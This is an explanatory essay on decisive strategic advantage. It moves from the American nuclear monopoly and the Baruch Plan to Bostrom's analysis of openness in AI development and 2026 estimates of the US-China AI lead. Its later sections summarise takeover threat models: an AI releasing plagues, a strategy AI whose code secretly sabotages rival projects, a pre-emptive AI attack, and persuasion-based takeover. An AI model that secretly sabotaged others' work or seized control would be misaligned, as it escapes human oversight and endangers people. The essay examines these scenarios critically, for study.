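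The Soviet army could have advanced into Western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1948. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later said that Soviet forces had fallen to about 2.9 million by 1948, far fewer than many Western officials feared but still about twice the American figure. Soviet troops were already in Germany, while most American reinforcements would have had to cross the Atlantic.

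Readers of KatjaGrace disagreed about how such a war would have gone. One suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its first few weapons, built more while the Soviet Union was in disarray, and dominated the world. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so the loss of a few more cities might only have provoked Stalin into taking the rest of Europe. The stockpile figures support the second reader's view, at least for the years until 1948.

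The arsenal that the United States could have built is harder to judge. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 4 bombs built in 1947, 43 in 1948 and 123 in 1949, which suggests that the government could have had hundreds by 1948 if it had hurried. It might have wrecked Soviet industry with them. To stop the Soviet Union from starting again, it would then have had to occupy or inspect a sixth of the world's land for decades, along with any other country that wanted a bomb. The United States therefore probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in these years. It may have been able to gain one, but only through a war effort that its voters, who had just brought the army home, would have been unlikely to support.

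### The proposal to threaten war

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. The most surprising was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. He wanted a world government with a monopoly of major weapons, and thought the Soviet Union was the main obstacle. In December 1947 he proposed that Western countries form an alliance strong enough to tell the Soviet Union to join it or face war. He thought the Soviet government would probably give in. If it did not, he argued, a war fought soon might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs.

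Scholars still argue over whether this was a call for preventive war. Perkins says it was a conditional one, since until 1948 Russell publicly expected the threat to work. Blitz says that threatening a war to prevent one is different from advocating it. Russell's own statements make him harder to defend. He became more pessimistic, and in a private letter of May 1948 he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In a 1959 BBC interview quoted by The Spectator (1996), he was asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, and replied that it was "entirely true".

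The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favored attacking the Soviet Union without first setting any conditions. The remark usually quoted, from a magazine article published in 1957, the year he died, is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Bostrom notes that von Neumann may have said it to impress anti-communist officials, and that nobody can know what he would have done if he had been in charge.

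Russell's plan depended on the Soviet Union believing the threat and on the United States being able to win quickly if it did not. When Russell spoke in December 1947, the United States had about 32 bombs by Gartner's count, so a quick victory was unlikely. Perkins concedes that Russell at first had his facts wrong about whether such a war could be won. The American diplomat George Kennan gave a different reason to doubt the plan in 1947, when he argued that open threats could make yielding too damaging for the Soviet government, even if it wanted to yield. To yield, Stalin would have had to accept foreign inspectors in full view of everyone he ruled.

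The US government never sent the ultimatum. The argument for war became more public after the Soviet test. Time's *Background For War* (1950) sets out the case that American superiority in atomic weapons would never again be so great. But the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, who had said he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

### The Baruch Plan

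The United States also tried to exchange its monopoly for international control. A committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a panel led by David Lilienthal had drafted a scheme for a world atomic agency. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present it. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with these powers:

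- It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest.
- It would bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control, starting with a survey of supplies.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know enough to recognise a secret bomb project.
- Its plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, so that no single country held them all.

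Countries that broke the rules would face severe penalties. Baruch wanted these to be swift because he estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants. He therefore insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this was his one major change to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, which left out enforcement to avoid seeming to distrust the Soviet Union.

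The order of events mattered as much as the powers. Under Baruch's plan, controls would come first, in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the system was working and the penalties were in place. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons at once by treaty, with enforcement measures to follow and the veto intact. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs, while Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

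Stalin had several reasons to refuse. Bostrom emphasises that other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty, or a plan that might lock in the American advantage even for a short time. In August 1945 he had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, finds that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely and improved the Soviet counter-proposals, partly to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

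Better terms might therefore have made no difference, but the United States did not offer any. It worried about Soviet troops in Europe after its own army had gone home, and it would not give up its bombs without controls it trusted. On 31 December 1946 the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

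The Authority would have been close to a singleton for one technology, with the right to stop any state from competing with it. But it would have had no army, so it would have had to rely on its members' forces, above all those of the United States, to punish a great power. American scientists would also still have known how to build a bomb after the existing ones were gone. Even if Baruch was sincere, Stalin could reasonably have seen the plan as a disguised form of American power.

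A leader's generous offers can fail for the same reason when the technology is defensive. In 1986 President Reagan offered to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines. But the 1946 talks were not entirely hopeless from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, which bears on present proposals for sharing control of AI.

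### Monopoly and advantage

The American case shows why a monopoly on a weapon does not by itself give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. The holder also needs enough of the weapon, a way to deliver it, protection against the victim's response, and a way to keep control afterwards. A company or state that alone had superintelligence would face similar problems. It might need months to build factories or robots before its AI's plans had much effect outside a computer, and its rivals could use that time to respond.

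The official American stockpile also kept growing after the monopoly ended, from 170 bombs in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953, while the Soviet Union was only starting to build its own. If the United States was ever close to a decisive advantage, it may have been closest in the early 1950s, when its rival already had a few bombs. The first country's opportunity can therefore continue after a second country gets the technology.

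That opportunity did end, as some officials had expected. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, thought the lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The lead lasted four years. A leader who expects an advantage to expire must use it, bargain with it or let it go. The United States tried to bargain but would not change its terms, and then it let the advantage go.

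American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is weak evidence that a democracy with a decisive advantage would not abuse it, though people sometimes cite it as such. The United States probably could not have taken over the world without unacceptable losses, so it may have held back for practical reasons rather than moral ones. Its refusal to send even an ultimatum is somewhat stronger evidence, since making a threat would have been easier than fighting a war. But NSC 68 objected to preventive war on practical as well as moral grounds, arguing that it would be hard to create a satisfactory international order afterward.

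### If domination were cheap

Bostrom argued that greater technological superiority would make a takeover more tempting. He imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. Such a country would not have to weigh millions of deaths against the benefits of world government, and a rule against killing would not forbid the attack. It would also need fewer people to carry out the attack and could be surer of the result. Modern nuclear arsenals would make this sort of disarmament much harder than it would have been in 1945, but the example is about what a leader would do if it were possible.

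With a still larger lead, the country might not need force at all. It could design a propaganda campaign so effective that most people elsewhere chose to lay down their arms in the name of global unity. If the country did this for everyone's benefit, and replaced arms races with a fair and representative world government, Bostrom was not sure there would be "even a cogent moral objection".

There are at least two objections to a well-intentioned takeover. First, people whom a superintelligence has persuaded, using arguments and images chosen because they work rather than because they are true, have not agreed in the ordinary sense, whereas Stalin was at least able to refuse the Baruch Plan. Second, whoever takes over the world also takes away everyone else's power to reverse the decision if the leader's intentions change or the next leader does not share them.

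These objections might persuade a government to hold back, but they would be weaker restraints than those of the 1940s. Truman had more than his conscience to restrain him, since a war would have been long, bloody and uncertain. A leader who could take over in an afternoon without hurting anyone would be restrained by little except principle and the fear of treacherous colleagues. Such a leader might also be pushed to act by the belief that a rival would soon be able to do the same.

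## How open and closed development change the size of the lead

A project can get far ahead only if its rivals fail to learn what it knows. In 2017, three years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined whether sharing research openly makes it more or less likely that anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, and how else it would affect the last stages of a race. The paper uses that term only twice and does not redefine it, so the book's definition still applies.

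Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific insights freely. Openness varies in both degree and kind. A laboratory could publish its safety methods but keep its code secret, or it could go further than the most open laboratories of the time and let outsiders watch its meetings by webcam. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu published much of their AI research in 2017, partly because talented researchers preferred employers who let them build a reputation.

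Bostrom judged openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he called the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls advanced AI to use it for the common good. Openness could affect both by speeding up AI development, tightening the race or letting more outsiders take part. He gave speed the least weight because a little more openness would probably not bring superintelligence much sooner. An earlier arrival would leave less time for safety research but bring the benefits sooner, which matters a great deal to people alive now.

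### When everyone has the algorithms

If all developers have the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected an open race to have more developers near the front. A small group would be less likely to capture the benefits of AI, and a singleton would be less likely to form.

Bostrom kept these two effects apart because a singleton can be democratic, and he thought that losing the chance of a singleton might be catastrophic. At some level of technology, it might become cheap to design a devastating microbe and very expensive to defend against one. If there were then many independent powers, somebody would eventually release such a microbe, by accident or on purpose. He also worried that competing owners would keep copying digital minds as workers until another copy earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware,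 and that a country that protected these workers' welfare would lose business to countries that did not.

In a close race, the leader also loses the option of pausing. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design, install and test. Nobody can start on it until the rest of the system works. A leader four months ahead that stops to do this work will be two months behind when it finishes. With enough competitors near the front, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards, so the careful team may give up the race without making anyone safer.

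A leader that wants a decisive strategic advantage as well as a safe system needs an even longer lead. In the timetable from *Superintelligence*, the last stage before strong superintelligence takes three months. A leader that paused for six months at the crossover point would need a lead of more than nine months to reach strong superintelligence before its rival reached the crossover.

Some safety methods might make the system perform worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. How large a handicap a leader can accept depends on how fast the field is moving. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, a leader four months ahead is about 2.2 times as efficient as its rival, so it can run at half speed and still be slightly ahead. A hundredfold handicap would use up a two-year lead. Bostrom thought that a leader with a large enough lead could accept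 a handicap for a while and use the time to find better control methods or to reach an agreement that prevented the launch of systems built with less care.

### When each project works in secret

In a closed race, he expected algorithmic breakthroughs to be "lumpy, stochastic, and local". One company might find a missing insight by luck, and nobody else would have it. He thought this more likely than one company acquiring most of the world's computing power. Many countries have computing power, money can buy it, and governments can partly control it.

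Secrecy also favours large groups, since each project has to make every discovery itself. Bostrom illustrated this in a note with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Key ideas occur to each researcher at random at a rate r, and an AI needs k of them. The chance that n researchers working together for y years find all k ideas is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k

The table takes a period in which a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding any particular idea.

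| Ideas needed | One researcher | At least one of ten working separately | A team of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 8.7% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 25% |

The ten-person team is almost 300 times as likely to succeed as one person when three ideas are missing, but it does no better than ten people who never speak to each other when only one is missing.

This creates an exception to the rule that openness works against small groups. Openness spreads every idea but the last, so it puts all researchers in the first row of the table. If powerful hardware is already plentiful, a very small group that has the last idea could use it at once. If hardware is scarce, the same group could not afford the chips it needed, and the owners of the chips would win. Bostrom did not know whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck, so he took no position on whether openness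 would help or hurt today's governments and large companies.

### Why many AIs might not be safer

Bostrom doubted one hoped-for benefit of an open race, that it would produce many AIs of similar ability and the others could restrain any one that went wrong. The others might be out of human control too, and competition among them might not protect humans, just as competition among humans did little to protect other hominid species. AIs built on one design could all have the same flaw, and openness makes shared designs more likely. The AIs might also interact in ways that nobody foresaw, as much simpler trading programs did in the Flash Crash of 2010. A balance between them might not last, because one AI or coalition could make a breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

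He described conditions under which the hope would come true. AIs with different goals might compete for human customers as companies do, with none strong enough to seize power even with allies. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever coalition was winning. Even if having several AIs did help, a single developer could more easily keep them evenly matched.

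### His verdict on each kind of openness

| What a project shares | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Risky late in the race because it tightens competition; early on it may do little harm, since the information would spread anyway |
| Data | Much like code, with people's privacy to protect as well |
| Safety methods | Good, provided that sharing them does not reveal too much else |
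| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: governments and the public can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals who expect to gain from the winner's success have less reason to rush |

Bostrom argues for letting outsiders examine AI systems because a team that overestimates its system's safety may not find out, though it would soon notice if it had overestimated the system's capabilities. Safety work therefore gains more than capability work from people who do not share the team's optimism. If projects were open about their capabilities, a government could also tell when to take over a leading project. A takeover would be less useful if projects shared their code, because many others would already have the knowledge.

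A project could try to get the benefits of both policies by publishing early and closing later. Bostrom pointed out that a project that can close whenever it likes has not really promised to share anything, and the hope of sharing was one of the main reasons for openness. Overall, he tentatively concluded that a tighter race looked bad for anyone trying to minimise the risk of human extinction or something similar, but better for people who mainly want a share of the benefits within their own lifetimes.

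### The lead in 2026

The present race is partly open. The leading American companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The best Chinese models are open-weight. Bostrom did not treat weights as a separate kind of openness, and they don't fit neatly into his scheme because a company that publishes them releases a finished system but can still keep secret the data and methods a rival would need to build the next one.

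Companies have also switched policy, as he expected they might. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, though it then said it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu switched from closed to open models after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

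Most estimates of the lead start from a follower's model, find the first leading model that did as well, and count the time between them. The table collects results from the research group Epoch AI; from CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI; from the UK AI Security Institute, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026); and from the AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

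| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind American ones | since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Import AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
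| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, behind closed ones | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, behind closed ones | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The choice of test accounts for much of the spread. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI put it eight months behind. On a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, so the private result is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

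The same thing happened on a larger scale during the year. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found in April that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat a recent Anthropic flagship in a popular ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that the six-to-twelve-month lead American officials had counted on might be gone. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When given 41 flaws in browser software to exploit, K3 did not gain full control through any of them, while the best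 American models did so through an average of 20.

By December some Chinese observers thought the gap was widening again. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), cites a ranking in which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and comes twelfth. Qi acknowledges that the ranking had just switched to harder, less public tests and that the same model had been fourth under the old ones, but thinks the new tests measure what matters.

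Twelfth place is compatible with a lag of only 93 days, because three American companies can release many models in three months. The lag also depends on the measurement date. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that. It will drop again with the next Chinese release, so a single measurement is weak evidence of the trend.

All these figures compare publicly available models. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits one month, the real gap is three months longer than the published one. The private gap is the one that matters for a decisive strategic advantage, because a laboratory can use a model for AI research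 before releasing it.

On Bostrom's timetable, a public lead of three to eight months might or might not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. It would rarely be long enough to also allow for his six-month pause.

### How the followers keep up

Chinese laboratories have stayed this close with much less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

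Ideas spread quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several laboratories had their own versions within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, was 130 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure when it came out. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. But a follower that understood a new idea on the day of release would still have to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

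Followers can also learn from the leader's finished model by collecting many of its answers and training their own models on them, which the industry loosely calls distillation. DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models on R1's output. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 80 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73 per cent, one with 7 billion solved 56 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 per cent.

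Distillation does not take much data. R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the length of a short word), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory match the broad abilities of a leading model with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the tasks their makers had in mind, and they still need a lot of trial-and-error training to reason well in new settings.

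Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, made the same accusation against Moonshot, and it presents K3's weak hacking results as support. Those results are only slight evidence of distillation, because a laboratory short of chips for the last stages of training might show the same pattern.

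American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, and the essay *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American laboratories have since made central to their own models. Distillation may also confirm Bostrom's worry about shared flaws. If much of the world trains its models on the answers of two or three American models, AIs will vary less than the number of developers suggests.

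A leader that pauses may lose its lead more slowly if its rivals depend on it for their progress. Bostrom assumed that rivals keep going at full speed when the leader stops. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A rival four months behind that keeps its full speed catches up after four months of a pause. If it moves only half as fast without new American models to learn from, catching up takes eight months, enough time for the leader to do six months of control work. *America First* also argues that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere.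 Neither essay can quantify this slowdown. It might also come late, because a follower can keep learning from models already on sale until it catches up with them.

A leader can stop most distillation by not selling its best model, or by selling it only to customers it trusts, but neither measure prevents theft. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the whole system, even if the laboratory had never released it. The lead in models would immediately fall from months to zero.

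A lead in the ability to use the model might last much longer. If one side has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the model to do AI research. In the earlier growth equation, that makes its research up to ten times as fast, or about three times as fast if λ, the measure of how much extra researchers help, is one half. A side with fewer chips that stole the model would fall behind again unless it kept stealing newer models.

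### Chips

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. It has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but it lags because Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the shortfalls in chip performance and production and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

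Chinese companies have not had to rely on Huawei, so they are not 25 times worse off. They have smuggled Nvidia chips into the country and rented others in data centres abroad. Renting alone would give them the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in the South China Morning Post that ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud").

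That forecast appeared in October, before new American restrictions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that the American government and laboratories moved against smuggling, renting and distillation all at once in November, and expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from between three and six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both forecasts date from the last days of November, too early to tell how well the restrictions would work.

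### Which matters more, algorithms or chips?

If algorithms spread and chips do not, the lead depends on hardware, as Bostrom's open case implies. He expected hardware to distribute power fairly widely, because many countries and companies own computers. But in 2026 one American company designs most of the best AI chips, and the American government decides who may buy them. Sharing algorithms under these conditions would take away the leader's secrets but not its largest advantage, which is access to chips. It would do much less to prevent a singleton than it would if chips were evenly spread.

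A serious objection to putting so much weight on chips is that better methods can make up for a shortage of them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. K2.5 scores almost as well as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If modest computing power is enough to reach the frontier, export controls may not keep anyone away from it for long.

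K2.5 came out more than five months after GPT-5, though, and by then OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-5.2. Better algorithms also help the leader. If they made every chip six times as productive each year, the gain over two years would be 36-fold, more than most laboratories could get by buying hardware. But if every laboratory learned the algorithms, one with ten times as many chips would still be ahead by a factor of ten because of its hardware, even if algorithms accounted for nearly all of the progress.

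On the same assumption, and if the leader's training runs stay the same size, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips should be about 15 months behind. The measured lags are mostly between three and eight months, so followers must be making up a good part of the shortage in other ways, probably through distillation and clever engineering. If the leader's training runs are growing, the expected lag is shorter and followers are making up less of the shortage. Either way, the estimate suggests that cutting off distillation could lengthen the lead by months without any change in who has the chips.

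Having more chips also helps a laboratory find new algorithms. According to Epoch AI, laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, and some discoveries, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring larger gains at larger training scales. It concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power probably cannot compete at the frontier, but it does not rule out that one large breakthrough could change this. Such a breakthrough would help a laboratory with less computing power most if it kept the idea secret, as in Bostrom's closed case, with the follower making the discovery.

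A government that wants to preserve a lead therefore has more use for controls on chips than for secrecy about published science, which cannot be made secret again. It still needs to protect model weights and its laboratories' future discoveries. A large enough advantage in chips might also restore the option to pause, since Bostrom thought that a coalition well ahead in computing power could accept slower and safer systems. How long such an advantage would last depends on Chinese industry. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve a great deal by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia, while Epoch AI considers anything beyond the next two or three years hard to predict.

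## Lesser advantages, and domination without a sudden takeoff

The United States leads China in chips and models, but it cannot dictate to China. Several terms describe leads that fall short of a decisive strategic advantage, some only narrowly. The leads differ in what the holder could do, to whom and for how long.

| Advantage | What the holder can do | To whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
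| First-mover advantage | Win customers, earn more, set standards | Competitors in the same field | Until they catch up, unless the lead feeds itself |
| Primacy or hegemony | Set most of the rules and win most disputes | Most states, but not a great power that is willing to fight | Often decades, until another power rises |
| Decisive military advantage | Win a war even against a nuclear power | States without superintelligence | Until another state builds it |
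| Strategic monopoly | Decide what happens to its rivals | All rival states | Possibly for good |
| Major strategic advantage | Kill ten million people or more | Human society in general | Long enough to attack |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Dominate the world completely | Everyone | No minimum in Bostrom's definition |

A first-mover advantage comes from arriving early. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma distinguishes early leads in AGI that bring temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves and become lasting economic dominance. Governments may start racing before they know which kind of lead they are racing for. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage", which is far more than being first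 usually brings.

Primacy, or hegemony, is the position of the strongest state in what political scientists call "anarchy", a system of independent states with no authority above them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in an online discussion, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy in which other states were its subordinates.

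Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use "decisive military advantage" for what superintelligence might give the first state to build it. They say this would require a very fast jump in military capability, because otherwise rivals could keep up through projects of their own or attack the leader's project before it finished. The new capability would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. They are less sure that being first to AGI would bring such an advantage, since the gains might go to the state that spread AGI through its economy best. A state could also have a decisive military advantage and still be unable to govern the countries it defeated.

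Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of advantage that an AI "superweapon" might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents, for example by wrecking their power grids with a cyberweapon, but those opponents could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome nuclear deterrence as well. A strategic monopoly is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, except that a company or an AI might also hold the latter.

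Bostrom's definition does not require the advantage to last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that requirement, describing a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power "and to sustain that position indefinitely". The difference matters when striking first is enough to win, because two rivals could then both have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense at the same time, though neither could count on keeping it.

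### The power to destroy

Kaj Sotala wanted a term for AI systems that could do terrible harm without being able to take over. His paper *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) defines a major strategic advantage as a lead, in technology or anything else, that is "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more.

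The definition also fits the United States and Russia, since either could kill far more people than that within hours. Several parties can have a major strategic advantage at once, and the advantage does not let any of them govern the others. A ruler has to collect taxes, replace disobedient officials and put down revolts, year after year. Threats of destruction work poorly for this, because carrying them out would destroy what the ruler wanted to control. North Korea can deter an invasion by threatening Seoul, but it cannot use the same threat to govern South Korea.

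An AI that destroyed civilisation would also have to survive afterwards. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, points out that an AI would gain little by destroying civilisation if it still needed electricity from power stations that people ran, so it would have to be able to rebuild. One of his readers, Vadim Kosoy, added that the protection this dependence gives people will weaken as they automate more of the infrastructure.

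An AI might attack even if it would probably lose. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Suppose one has a 10 per cent chance of success now and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year, but there is an 85 per cent chance that the other will move first. Waiting then gives it only a 7.5 per cent chance, so it does better to attack now, even though the attack will probably fail and may kill millions of people. A government that expected to fall behind might reason the same way.

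### An edge in one skill

Most arguments about decisive strategic advantage assume a fast takeoff, because an AI far better than people at everything could presumably overcome any defence. Sotala asked instead which skills an AI would need, and how good it would have to be at them compared with its opponents. In his example, an AI is better at biological warfare than the world is at defending against it and moderately good at logistics and production, but could be mediocre at everything else. It releases deadly plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with legally purchased drone factories and takes over the facilities people have abandoned.

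Sotala thought that a small edge might be enough, because attack may be easier than defence. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued that defenders have to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. A defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts. But a single successful attack would have to be devastating to bring down a society. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used a method that the United States had not prepared for, but they came nowhere near overthrowing its government. Schneier also wrote that society usually wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

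The size of the advantage an attacker needs also depends on what it wants to preserve. An AI that did not care about people could use weapons that kill indiscriminately, while one that wanted to keep everyone alive would need more sophisticated methods. Countries generally avoid using engineered diseases because the disease could spread back to them. A government that wanted to rule a functioning world would therefore need a larger or more precise advantage than Sotala's AI, so his example is better evidence about hostile AIs than about states that want to dominate others.

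Another of Sotala's scenarios is slower and less violent. Google follows the advice of a strategy AI and grows richer and more influential until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, code the AI wrote secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Officially, the AI only gives advice, and the scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in its abilities.

### A lead of months when progress is fast

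Christiano expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast for the sake of argument. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He started with military history, arguing that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

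A lead of this size does not guarantee control after the fighting. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons decades ahead of the Taliban's and drove the group from power within months, but the Taliban were back in power 20 years later. An army sent back in time would also lack the fuel, spare parts and factories it depended on.

According to Kokotajlo, a project could get this far ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. It could use everyone else's published discoveries and keep its own secret. Suppose that a leader makes 12 discoveries a month, nine rivals make 10 each, and all of them keep their discoveries secret. After a year the leader has 144 and each rival has 120, although the rivals have 1,080 between them. The leader's margin over each rival grows by two discoveries a month.

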